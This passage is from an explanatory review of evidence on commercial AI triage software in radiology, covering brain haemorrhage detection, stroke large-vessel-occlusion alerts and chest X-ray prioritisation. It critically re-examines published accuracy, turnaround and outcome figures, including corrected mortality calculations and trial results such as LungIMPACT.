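| Ginat | 8,723 | about 20% | 88.4% | 96.1% | 85.9% |
| Voter and colleagues | 3,605 | 9.7% | 92.3% | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Zia and colleagues | 1,446 | 14.7% | 85.7% | 96.8% | 81.8% |
| Seyam and colleagues | 3,017 | 14.3% | 87.2% | 93.9% | 70.5% |
| Geneva study | 2,153 | 15.4% | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |

Ginat does not state the prevalence, but it can be calculated from the accuracy and the 21% of scans that the tool flagged. Sensitivity in all five hospitals was below 94.5%, the pooled estimate from 51 studies in the meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*. Those studies include research software and tests on public image collections.

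Many correct flags concern bleeds that doctors already know about, so a PPV above 80% does not mean that most flags are useful. In Melbourne, the tool flagged 220 scans, of which 136 came from inpatients, often as follow-up for a known haemorrhage. Only 46 of the 220 were correct flags on emergency patients. The PPV was 93% for inpatients and 65% in the emergency department, where an early warning matters more. Aidoc later added a "follow-up" label for patients whose scans it had flagged within the past seven days. In Ginat's study, too, about 80% of the flags were on inpatients' scans.

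### Missed bleeds and false alarms

Many of the errors occur because fresh blood looks white on a CT but fades over days and weeks until it resembles the brain around it. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, the tool found only 9 of 27 chronic (old) subdural haemorrhages. Of the 30 bleeds it missed in Melbourne, 19 were subacute, meaning the blood was no longer fresh.

The tool also misses fresh blood in thin layers. In Geneva it missed 53 of 331 bleeds, including 15 small subarachnoid haemorrhages and 19 acute subdural haemorrhages that were 2 to 5 mm thick. Most of the missed subdural haemorrhages lay along the falx or the tentorium, folds of membrane that separate parts of the brain and look fairly bright themselves.

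A missed bleed matters less if it is old and stable. Seyam and colleagues consider the low detection rate for chronic subdural bleeds acceptable in a triage tool. They are more concerned about the 7 of 31 acute subarachnoid haemorrhages that the tool missed. These were in the grooves on the brain's surface, where bleeding usually has a cause other than a burst aneurysm.

Dense material other than blood causes false alarms. Of the 101 false alarms in Geneva, 35 came from thickened membranes, 16 from dense masses, 16 from image artefacts, 10 from calcium deposits and 10 from blood vessels. Radiologists generally recognise these at a glance. Voter and colleagues, however, looked for image features that could explain the tool's lower accuracy at their hospital and found none.

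The Geneva study also compared the tool with the trainee radiologists on duty, who did not see its results. The trainees found 96.4% of the bleeds, with a specificity of 99.6%. The software detected 6 of the 12 bleeds they missed, so it might be useful as a second check. This use differs from triage, and its value depends on how serious the extra bleeds are. When Zia and colleagues ran the tool on 2,916 older scans, they found two small bleeds that the radiologists had missed and nobody had followed up. Neither patient had suffered lasting harm.

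### Do flags get scans read sooner?

The best-documented prospective test found no benefit. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (2024), Savage and colleagues compared radiologists' work with and without a triage and notification system at one centre. Enesco reports in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* that the mean turnaround for scans with bleeding was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it. A wait that long should have left room for improvement, although some of it may have been the time radiologists took to finish the report after seeing the bleed.

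The software did not make the radiologists more accurate either. Their specificity was slightly higher without it, at 99.8% compared with 99.3%. Among 1,000 patients with no bleeding, radiologists would wrongly report a bleed in about two without the software and seven with it.

At least one randomised trial, by Wismüller and Stockmaster in 2020, has measured reporting time. Zia and colleagues cite it as evidence that Aidoc's tool can shorten the turnaround of flagged scans. *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* is also described in its title as a randomised clinical trial, but its main finding is about how accurately doctors read scans with the software's help.

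How a tool presents its flags may explain some of the disappointing results. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) comments on a study in which O'Neill and colleagues introduced one tool in three stages at a busy academic practice. The tool first showed a pop-up on a side monitor, then marked flagged scans in the reading list, and finally moved them up the list. Neither the pop-up nor the mark affected waiting time. Once the tool reordered the list, flagged scans waited an average of 12.0 minutes and unflagged scans 15.5, after adjustment for queue length. The gain was largest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine.

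Three and a half minutes is a small gain for an emergency. The flag's real effect may be even smaller, because the comparison is between different patients, and a doctor may already have phoned the radiologist about some of those with bleeding.

A tool can also change the reading order by giving radiologists better information and letting them choose which scan to read next. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow*, studied a Korean tool that puts a score from 0 to 100 next to each scan in the list. The share of bleeds that radiologists read in the first quarter of the day's scans rose from 49% in the 35 days before installation to 76% in the 35 days after.

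The mean turnaround for scans with bleeding fell from 1,452 to 870 minutes, but it also fell from 2,084 to 1,184 minutes for scans without bleeding. Moving some scans forward in the queue cannot speed up the rest, so something else must have made the department faster. The change in reading order is therefore much better evidence that the tool worked than the nearly ten-hour drop in turnaround for scans with bleeding.

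Without such a comparison, a general change in the department can also hide a benefit. In Melbourne, the mean turnaround for scans with bleeding rose from 66.7 to 80.0 minutes after installation, while for scans without bleeding it rose from 90.9 to 133.2 minutes. The department had evidently become slower for other reasons. Among emergency patients with bleeding, turnaround fell by 3.7 minutes, which was not statistically significant. (The paper's abstract gives a 35.6% increase for all scans with bleeding, but this is the figure for inpatients. The overall increase was 20%.)

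The tool also had little chance to help at the Melbourne hospital. Its alerts appeared on separate computers, and 9 of the 26 radiologists who answered a survey never used it. Emergency doctors there could already tell radiologists in a nearby reading room which patients to prioritise, and the radiologists didn't think their department had the problem the tool was meant to solve.

### From 512 minutes to 19

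The most famous result in this field comes from software that Geisinger, a US health system, developed itself. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues trained it on 37,074 head CTs (*Advanced machine learning in action*, 2018). For three months, the software then changed routine scans to "stat" whenever it detected a bleed. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans it changed and 512 minutes for those that stayed routine.

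The figure is so large because these scans started as routine outpatient scans, which may wait until radiologists have read all the emergency and inpatient scans. That can take until the next day. Changing a scan's label to "stat" lets it skip this wait, which emergency scans don't have.

Ginat's results show the same contrast in Chicago, where Aidoc's tool moved flagged scans up the list. The table gives the time until a radiologist first opened the scan.

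| Patients | Flagged scans | Mean wait, unflagged | Mean wait, flagged | Median wait, unflagged | Median wait, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 201 | 85 min | 72 min | 16 min | 14 min |
| Inpatients | 1,457 | 390 min | 352 min | 298 min | 298 min |
| Outpatients | 39 | 674 min | 70 min | 326 min | 35 min |

In a study of 8,723 scans, the time difference was not significant for emergency patients. For outpatients it averaged about ten hours, but only 39 of their scans were flagged.

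Outpatients could save the most time, but the software may work least well for them. They are more likely to have old, faded bleeds, and in Melbourne the tool found only 7 of the 13 bleeds in outpatients. Many such bleeds are also less urgent than those in an emergency department, so saving ten hours for an outpatient may help less than saving ten minutes for someone whose bleed is still growing.

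Reviewers still quote the Geisinger result without mentioning that the scans were routine. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes it as a reduction in detection time "from 512 to 19 min".

### Why 11.9 minutes against 70.9 is not time saved

A study from Türkiye, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir, 2026), makes a common error in measuring time. It reports a mean "interpretation time" of 11.9 minutes for the software and 70.9 minutes for radiologists, and describes the 59-minute difference as clinically important.

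The software's time runs from the upload of the images to its automated result. The radiologists' time runs from the arrival of the images to the signed report, so it includes the wait in the queue, other work, dictation and final checks. Suppose a radiologist opens a scan after 10 minutes, phones the emergency department after 13 and signs the report after 71. A flag at 11.9 minutes would save no time because the radiologist would already be reading the scan, even though the two published times differ by 59 minutes.

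The radiologists in this study did not see the software's results, so the software could not have led to an earlier diagnosis for any patient. Damar and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are not equivalent, but conclude that the software offers "a significant reduction in interpretation time".

The tool, hStroke CT, is made by the Istanbul company Hevi AI, and the paper does not mention any FDA clearance. Its PPV of 92.9% depends on an unusual group of patients, 62.7% of whom had bleeding. With the same sensitivity (94.0%) and specificity (87.9%), the PPV would be about 46% if one scan in ten showed a bleed.

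Even the time the software takes depends mostly on how a hospital moves its data. Villringer, Sokiranski and colleagues (2024), in *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow*, timed each step for a German tool at three hospitals. The median total was between 9 and 12 minutes, of which the analysis took 18 seconds and the rest went on transferring the images and registering them in a database.

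### Deaths, disability and time in hospital

The strongest claim that these tools help patients comes from a hospital in Israel. In *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023) compared patients with bleeding in the brain in 2017, before the hospital installed Aidoc's tool, with those in 2019. They report that mortality fell from 27.7% to 17.5% within 30 days and from 31.8% to 21.7% within 120 days. Average disability at discharge also fell, from 3.17 to 2.84 on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

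The mortality figures have a serious flaw. In calculating 30-day mortality, Kotovich and colleagues left out patients who died after day 30, although they should count as survivors. They made the same mistake in 120-day mortality with patients who died after day 120. This matters mainly because the two groups had different follow-up. The data ran to May 2020, so the hospital could record late deaths for at least 28 months in the 2017 group but for as little as four months in the 2019 group. The paper reports the counts needed to add these patients back.

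| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with bleeding | 289 | 298 |
| Died within 30 days | 63 | 48 |
| Died from day 31 to day 120 | 14 | 15 |
| Died later | 47 | 8 |
| No recorded death | 165 | 227 |
| 30-day mortality, as published | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| 30-day mortality, all patients | 21.8% | 16.1% |
| 120-day mortality, as published | 31.8% | 21.7% |
| 120-day mortality, all patients | 26.6% | 21.1% |

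With all patients included, the fall in 30-day mortality shrinks from about 10 percentage points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant in a simple test (p ≈ 0.08). The same is true at 120 days (p ≈ 0.12). A 6-point fall would still be very valuable if the tool caused it, but there are other possible explanations. The share of patients on blood thinners, who had a higher death rate in 2017, dropped from 41.8% to 28.8%. That alone would account for about one of the 6 points.

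It is also unclear how the tool could have saved so many lives. CT turnaround fell only from 8.24 to 7.2 (the paper doesn't state the unit), and the difference was not significant. Kotovich and colleagues suggest that the flags may have made radiologists more alert to subtle bleeds, but they did not measure whether radiologists missed fewer bleeds.

To check for general changes in care, the researchers also looked at patients with heart attacks or with strokes caused by a blocked artery. Mortality in these patients did not fall, which makes a hospital-wide improvement less likely. But treatment of bleeding in particular may have improved for other reasons, and the number of stroke patients almost doubled between the two years, so the hospital's patients or its records may have changed as well. The improvement in disability does not depend on the length of follow-up, but it was only just significant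 (p = 0.044) and has the same alternative explanations.

Seyam and colleagues found no fall in mortality, which was 16.4% before they installed the tool and 16.8% afterwards. If these rates cover all their patients with bleeding, roughly 210 before and 430 after, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The result is therefore consistent even with the corrected figures from Israel. The tool showed a pop-up without reordering the radiologists' worklist, and it had little effect on the next steps in care. The mean time until a radiologist told the emergency department about a bleed went from 70 to 63 minutes, and the mean time until the department called in another specialist went from 166 to 163.

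Faster diagnosis also may not lead to faster treatment. According to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, Bark and colleagues found that timely detection by software did not lead doctors to escalate treatment sooner.

Results for length of stay are mixed. Kotovich and colleagues cite a study by Petry and colleagues in which patients with bleeding had shorter hospital stays after a tool was installed, but in their own study the change from 19.5 to 18.0 days was not significant. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a study by Davis and colleagues and credits a tool with shortening report turnaround from 67 to 59 minutes and length of stay from 471 to 425 minutes. Saving eight minutes on the report could hardly shorten a stay by 46 minutes, so other changes probably contributed.

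None of these studies shows whether patients have surgery sooner, and no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether triage tools reduce death or disability from bleeding. A trial would need about 1,250 patients with bleeding in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 30% to 25%, by the calculation given earlier. The Israeli study had fewer than 300 in each group.

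## Do stroke alerts speed treatment and improve recovery?

Alerts for large vessel occlusion (LVO) probably bring treatment forward by about ten minutes in hospitals that can remove the clot themselves. They may save more time in hospitals that have to transfer patients, but the evidence for this is weaker. No randomised trial has shown that the alerts improve recovery.

### From the scan to the clot removal

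A patient with a suspected stroke has a plain head CT to look for bleeding, often followed immediately by a CT angiogram. If the angiogram shows a blocked large artery, a specialist decides whether to attempt thrombectomy, in which a doctor passes a catheter up from the groin and pulls out the clot. Many patients also get a clot-dissolving drug, a treatment called thrombolysis.

Thrombectomy is mostly available only at larger hospitals, called comprehensive stroke centres. In England, nearly three quarters of stroke patients first go to their nearest hospital that offers thrombolysis, which usually cannot perform thrombectomy (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*). According to the FDA's summary for ContaCT, reproduced by Innolitics, patients who went straight to a thrombectomy centre had the artery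 reopened a median of 202 minutes after the stroke began, compared with 311.5 minutes for those transferred from another hospital.

A stroke alert bypasses the radiologist's reading list and reaches the whole team's phones within minutes, along with the images and a group chat. The team can start preparing before the radiologist has read the scan and phoned a specialist. Part of the gain comes from this better communication, which doesn't require image analysis. The review *Streamlining Acute Stroke Processes and Data Collection* describes a project that used group texts to report each patient's treatment time and examined the slow cases. The time from arrival to thrombolysis fell from 82 to 56 minutes.

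### The Houston trial

The best evidence on speed comes from *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a stepped-wedge trial of Viz.ai's FDA-cleared software at four comprehensive stroke centres in the Houston area between January 2021 and February 2022. All four hospitals spent the first four months without alerts, then switched them on one at a time, about six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare.

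The trial included 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy. Of these, 140 had it before their hospital adopted the alerts or during a two-week transition, and 103 had it afterwards.

| Outcome | Before | After | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to start of thrombectomy, median | 100 min | 88 min | −11.2 min (−18.2 to −4.2) |
| First CT to start of thrombectomy, median | 85 min | 72 min | −9.8 min (−16.9 to −2.6) |
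| Arrival to thrombolysis, median | 30 min | 28 min | −3.5 min (−9.1 to 2.2) |
| Independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.3 (0.42 to 4.0) |
| Died | 31% | 13% | −19 points (−29 to −9) |

The differences in time come from a model that adjusts for age, sex and stroke severity. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference in independence. The interval for deaths is calculated directly from the counts, 44 of 140 and 13 of 103, without adjustment.

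Saving 11 minutes cannot plausibly explain a fall in deaths from 31% to 13%. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the reason is unclear. They note that a blocked internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death, was less common in the later group (13% compared with 21%), although that difference could be due to chance. The later group also had slightly less brain damage on the first scan.

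The interval for independence, 0.42 to 4.0, is too wide to be useful. It is also much wider than expected for 243 patients, so the 90-day score was probably missing for many of them.

### What the design can rule out

US hospitals constantly work to shorten the time from arrival to thrombectomy, because their certification as stroke centres depends on it. A simple before-and-after study could not separate the resulting improvements from the effect of the software. In the Houston trial, a general improvement should also have appeared in the hospitals still waiting for the alerts.

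However, the main analysis did not adjust for the date of treatment. Adjusting for it hardly changed the estimate, at 11.3 minutes, but widened the interval to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. With only four hospitals, standard methods also tend to give intervals that are too narrow. The saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The trial's design cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of the other changes that came with it. Viz.ai's staff gave two days of training at each hospital shortly before the launch, and local leaders met with the company every week. Doctors also knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded, which may have made them respond faster. Because the trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, it also cannot show whether the alerts led to more thrombectomies or how much time false alarms took up.

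A later analysis of the trial, *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that communication matters. The time to thrombectomy fell by 2.6 minutes for each extra chat comment per patient (95% interval 0.1 to 5.1), but the number of users made no clear difference. Teams that write more may simply be better organised, and four hospitals are too few to tell whether that explains the result. One of the researchers has received consultancy fees from Viz.ai for unrelated work.

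### Before-and-after studies

Most other US studies compare a hospital before and after it installed an alert tool. Hassan and colleagues reported faster transfers and thrombectomy in two such studies, published in 2020 and 2022. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* summarises a study of 262 patients by Field and colleagues, in which the time from arrival to thrombectomy fell by 15 minutes at the main hospital and transfers from smaller hospitals became 37 minutes faster. The 15-minute reduction is close to the Houston result, but no randomised trial has confirmed the time saved on transfers.

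*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster thrombectomy with Viz LVO. One author works for Viz.ai. The study covers 222 patients from July 2018 to July 2022, long enough for much else to change, and the pandemic began during that period.

Not every hospital improved. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence*, a study on the website of the British company Brainomix, the time to thrombectomy was 156 minutes before installation and 157 after. The share of potentially eligible patients who had the procedure stayed at 31%.

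Studies that include only treated patients have another weakness, because a tool may change who gets treated. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by comparing all patients who had a CT angiogram for a suspected stroke before and after the hospital installed RAPID LVO, another FDA-cleared tool.

### More thrombectomies in England

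Nagaratnam and colleagues studied all 107 hospitals in England that admit patients with acute stroke, 26 of which introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke between early 2020 and the start of 2022. Besides detecting blockages, the software measures early brain damage and processes scans of blood flow, which is more than the FDA allows a triage tool to do. Any benefit may therefore come from these additional functions.

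The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% in the 26 hospitals, an increase that NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) describes as a doubling. The share also rose in the other 81 hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If it had grown in the same proportion in the 26 hospitals, it would have reached about 3.7%. The software might explain the remaining difference, about 9 extra thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients.

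The true effect could be larger, because 56 of the other 81 hospitals were also using AI software by the end of the study. It could also be smaller, because the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random and may have improved their stroke care in other ways at the same time.

The study also compares patients within the 26 hospitals. Thrombectomy was more common when doctors used the software (5.9%) than when they did not (3.4%), with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.57 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.86). These results are less reliable because doctors in some hospitals had to send scans to the software themselves, and they may have done so mainly for patients who already looked like candidates for treatment.

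The thrombolysis figures suggest that this happened. Patients whose doctors used the software were about twice as likely to get the drug (17.7% compared with 9.0%), but the thrombolysis rate at these hospitals fell from 15.0% to 13.2% as they adopted it, roughly in line with the other hospitals. If the software had caused the difference between patients, the rate should have risen.

In the best-known result on transfers, patients left the first hospital a median of 128 minutes after arrival with the software and 192 minutes without it, but doctors may have used it for the clearest cases, which are transferred faster anyway. At discharge, 47.1% of patients with the software and 45.6% without it were independent, and 10.5% of each group had died. Data on function after six months were available for only 22.6% of patients.

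NHS England funded the study. Four authors are Brainomix employees with share options, though according to the paper, investigators independent of the company did the analysis. The NHS had already rolled out AI software to every stroke centre in England by summer 2024, more than a year before the study came out.

### A different result in Catalonia

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software speeds up the decision to transfer a patient. Two small hospitals near Barcelona began sharing the results of Methinks Stroke Suite with the specialists who decide on transfers, and the study compared 129 patients transferred before this change with 136 transferred after it. The software has the CE mark required to sell a device in the EU.

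The decision to transfer patients came no sooner after stroke alerts were introduced. The median time from arrival to the request for an ambulance was 59 minutes before and 61 minutes after, an adjusted difference of −2.4 minutes (95% interval −6.2 to 4.5). But the time from arrival at the first hospital to thrombectomy fell by 31 minutes (95% interval 14 to 61).

A change in scanning probably explains much of the faster treatment, and a hospital could make the same change without buying any software. The share of patients who had a CT angiogram at the first hospital rose from 28% to 81%, so the share who needed more scans after the transfer fell from 79% to 42%. The researchers had expected the software to reduce the use of CT angiograms, because it can also look for blockages on a plain CT.

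Function after 90 days was about the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.01, 0.59 to 1.71). The later patients had also reached hospital sooner after their symptoms began, at a median of 100 minutes compared with 207, so the groups may not be comparable.

### Which blockages the tools miss

*Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst et al., 2023), an FDA-funded study, tested two FDA-cleared tools on consecutive patients with suspected stroke at two hospitals. The table shows how sensitivity fell as the study included more arteries.

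| Arteries counted | Tool at hospital A | Tool at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's own test | 97% | 87.8% |
| Internal carotid and first part of the middle cerebral (M1) | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| The same, plus the next branches (M2) | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All the large arteries near the base of the brain | 59.9% | 59.4% |

Sensitivity in the larger arteries was similar to what the makers reported at hospital B but 12 percentage points lower at hospital A, although the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023) describes it simply as similar. The tool at hospital A gave no result for 79 of 704 scans, compared with 20 of 642 at hospital B. The study used the original radiology report as the right answer, so it could not detect a blockage that both the radiologist and the software missed.

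Some of these misses are blockages that the tools weren't designed to find. The maker of the first tool claims only that it detects blockages in the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries, but doctors also treat blockages elsewhere. In the Houston trial, 70 of the 243 patients (29%) had a thrombectomy for a clot in an M2 branch or in the arteries at the back of the brain. In a 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA told doctors that a patient without an alert may still have an LVO.

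False alarms often come from arteries that have narrowed gradually. *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* cites a study of 650 scans with Viz LVO in which such narrowing caused 16 of the 31 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 77%.

Software can also catch blockages that radiologists overlook. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) reports that, of 224 blockages, a commercial tool in Sweden found 42 that radiologists had missed, with only 11 false alerts in about 2,800 scans. For these patients, an alert could matter far more than saving a few minutes, because without it they might not be treated at all.

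### Does each minute add four days of healthy life?

The estimate that the FDA relied on for ContaCT, 4.2 days of healthy life for each minute saved, comes from Meretoja and colleagues and concerns the time before thrombectomy:

healthy life gained = minutes saved before treatment × 4.2 days

This gives 216 days for the 51.4 minutes in Viz.ai's comparison of notification times and 47 days for the 11.2 minutes in Houston. The 216-day figure is misleading because the 51.4 minutes are time saved in notification, not in treatment.

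The time that alerts could save also varies. In the study of 650 scans, notification usually took 32 minutes and the software took 5, so the software could save at most about 27 minutes on average.

The estimate applies only to patients who have a thrombectomy. In the Catalan study, the software predicted a blockage from the plain CT scans of some transferred patients, and about a third of them never had a thrombectomy. Time may also matter less for people treated late, since doctors usually select them because their brain tissue is dying slowly. A quarter of the Houston patients arrived more than eight hours after they were last seen well. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that research linking faster treatment to better recovery often comes from trials with strict limits on age, severity and timing.

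A 2024 meta-analysis, *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)*, gives another way to estimate the benefit. For patients treated within four and a half hours, each hour saved multiplied the odds of independence after 90 days by 1.25 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.35). For 11.2 minutes, the multiplier is:

1.25^(11.2/60) ≈ 1.04

If 32% of patients would otherwise be independent, this raises the share to about 33%, or one more independent patient for every 110 treated. That would be a worthwhile gain for a phone alert, but a trial would need about 40,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Houston trial was far too small to confirm or rule out a benefit this size.

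### Medicare's add-on payment

FDA clearance lets a company sell its software but does not require anyone to pay for it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, normally pays hospitals a fixed sum for each inpatient stay, based largely on the diagnosis. A hospital that buys stroke software therefore has to cover the cost itself.

In 2020, Medicare began paying extra for the use of software that detects LVOs, starting with Viz LVO. To qualify, a technology must be new, cost more than the usual payment adequately covers, and offer a substantial clinical improvement over existing options. The last condition is stricter than the equivalence that a 510(k) requires.

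Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that Medicare granted the payment in recognition of improved patient outcomes, but the evidence at the time was limited. The Houston trial had not begun, and most published studies were before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals, such as the first one by Hassan and colleagues.

Use of the software rose sharply once the payments began, according to AuntMinnie's *How AI can flag critical imaging results for priority review and treatments*, and by the end of 2020 the FDA had cleared five triage tools for LVO. The temporary payments also affected later research. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite Medicare's decision as one reason they were reluctant to withhold the software for long. They therefore gave it to every hospital in turn, so no group went without alerts for the whole trial.

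## What is the evidence for triage of chest X-rays?

Triage software can get chest X-rays reported sooner, but the only large randomised trial with results did not find that it sped up the diagnosis of lung cancer. Most US triage tools for chest X-rays look for a collapsed lung instead, and no completed randomised trial appears to have tested whether flagging a collapsed lung helps the patient.

### What the tools flag

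Pneumothorax is the most common target. Zebra's HealthPNX flags it, and so does GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite, which runs on the X-ray machine itself. Lunit's INSIGHT CXR Triage and Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE flag both pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Annalise Enterprise also flags free air in the abdomen and collapsed vertebrae.

A product's name may not make clear what it does. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) entry for a March clearance gives the device name as "Annalise Enterprise", which the maker has used for both head CT and chest X-ray tools. The entry doesn't list the type of scan or the findings, so a hospital has to look for them in the separate summary.

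Chest X-rays suit triage because they are numerous and mostly not urgent. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* cites an estimate of 129 million in the United States in 2006. Some also wait a long time for a report. In England, the median wait for a report on an X-ray ordered by a general practitioner (GP) was two days in April 2025. In an emergency department, the treating doctor often looks at the X-ray well before the radiologist does, so a triage flag adds less.

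### Large, small and already treated

A pneumothorax usually appears as a thin line at the edge of the lung, with no lung markings beyond it. When a patient stands, the air rises to the top of the chest, where the line is easiest to see. Many of the sickest patients have to lie on their backs, so the air collects at the front and bottom of the chest and may show no clear edge. A fold of skin can produce a similar line in a patient without a pneumothorax.

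Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on X-rays taken while emergency and intensive care patients were lying down, and checked its results against CT. CXR-AID draws a heatmap on the image, so under US rules it would be detection software rather than a triage tool. The study counted each side of the chest separately, with 114 sides that had a pneumothorax and 340 that did not.

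| Pneumothoraces | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | 61.0% (50.6–70.4) |
| Larger than 35 mm | 97.4% (83.6–99.6) |
| 35 mm or smaller | 44.9% (33.3–57.1) |
| With a chest drain | 68% (54–79) |
| Without a chest drain | 66% (53–76) |

The first three results account for repeated scans of the same patient. The last two come directly from the paper's counts, 34 of 50 with a drain and 42 of 64 without.

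The difference by size is partly acceptable for triage, because doctors can often observe a pneumothorax of 35 mm or less after an injury without treating it. But a small one can become dangerous in a patient on a ventilator. The study also excluded 22 sides of the chest where doctors inserted a drain between the X-ray and the CT, and these may have included some of the most urgent cases.

Doctors would already have known about many of the pneumothoraces that the software found, since 34 of the 76 (45%) were on a side that already had a drain. The software also raised 19 false alarms, ten of them caused by skin folds and four by large air pockets from emphysema.

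### How a classifier can learn the drain

A chest drain is a tube that removes air or fluid from the space around the lung. Hospitals take many X-rays to check on lungs that already have a drain, so drains and pneumothoraces often appear together in training images. The drain is also much easier to see than the faint edge of a lung. A classifier learns whatever helps it match the labels, which do not specify which part of the image to use, so it may learn to rely on the drain.

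Suppose a collection has 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 800 of which show a drain, and 9,000 without a pneumothorax, 90 of which show a drain. A program that flags every drain and ignores the lungs would have these results:

- sensitivity: 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%
- specificity: 8,910 ÷ 9,000 = 99%
- PPV: 800 ÷ 890 = 90%

If a hospital used this program on newly arrived patients, none of whom had a drain yet, it would find no pneumothoraces. A real classifier would probably rely partly on the drain and partly on the lung, so it would miss only some of them, and the problem would be harder to notice. A test on stored X-rays from similar hospitals would not reveal the problem unless the maker reported sensitivity separately for patients without a drain. Annalise's 2025 summary has no such breakdown. Developers can reduce the risk by training on more X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

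CXR-AID showed no sign of this problem, as its sensitivity was almost the same with and without a drain. However, the groups were small, so the comparison could have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points.

### Reordering in simulation and in use

The early evidence on turnaround time came from simulations. In the Hamburg simulation described earlier, reordering the worklist more than halved the mean turnaround for pneumothorax, and a cap on waiting time removed most of the extra delay for cases the software missed.

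A Singapore hospital has since reported a much larger reduction. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) covers 1,054 chest X-rays that eight radiologists read twice. They first read the X-rays in order of arrival during routine work. At least four weeks later, they read stored copies in an order set by Lunit's software, with a second program drafting the reports. Mean turnaround, measured from the start of the reading session, fell from 876 minutes to 82.

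Reordering cannot explain most of the drop in turnaround, because turnaround also fell by 89% for normal X-rays, which the software put last. Faster reporting cannot explain all of it either. Each radiologist had about 132 X-rays to read. Even at four minutes each, twice the median in the first session, a radiologist working without a break would finish the average X-ray after about 264 minutes, but the actual average was 876. Other work and interruptions probably account for much of the rest. The second reading also came too late to affect any patient's care.

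AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest xray triage tool linked to fewer pulmonology referrals* describes a before-and-after study of a triage tool that also highlights abnormalities on the image. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% of about 5,100 X-rays in late 2024 to 4.2% of a similar number in late 2025. Referral rates alone cannot show whether this drop reflects fewer needless referrals or more missed disease.

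### LungIMPACT

The strongest evidence on reordering comes from LungIMPACT, a trial at five English hospital trusts reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It included 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had ordered between July 2023 and December 2024. The trial randomised whole days at each site. On some days, Qure.ai's qXR software notified the reading list of every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. On the other days it sent no notifications. Staff could see the software's marks on the image on all days, so the trial tested only the prioritisation.

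| Time from X-ray to | Median without prioritisation | Median with prioritisation | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

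The ratios compare geometric means, which are less affected by very long waits than ordinary averages are. The stage of cancer at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

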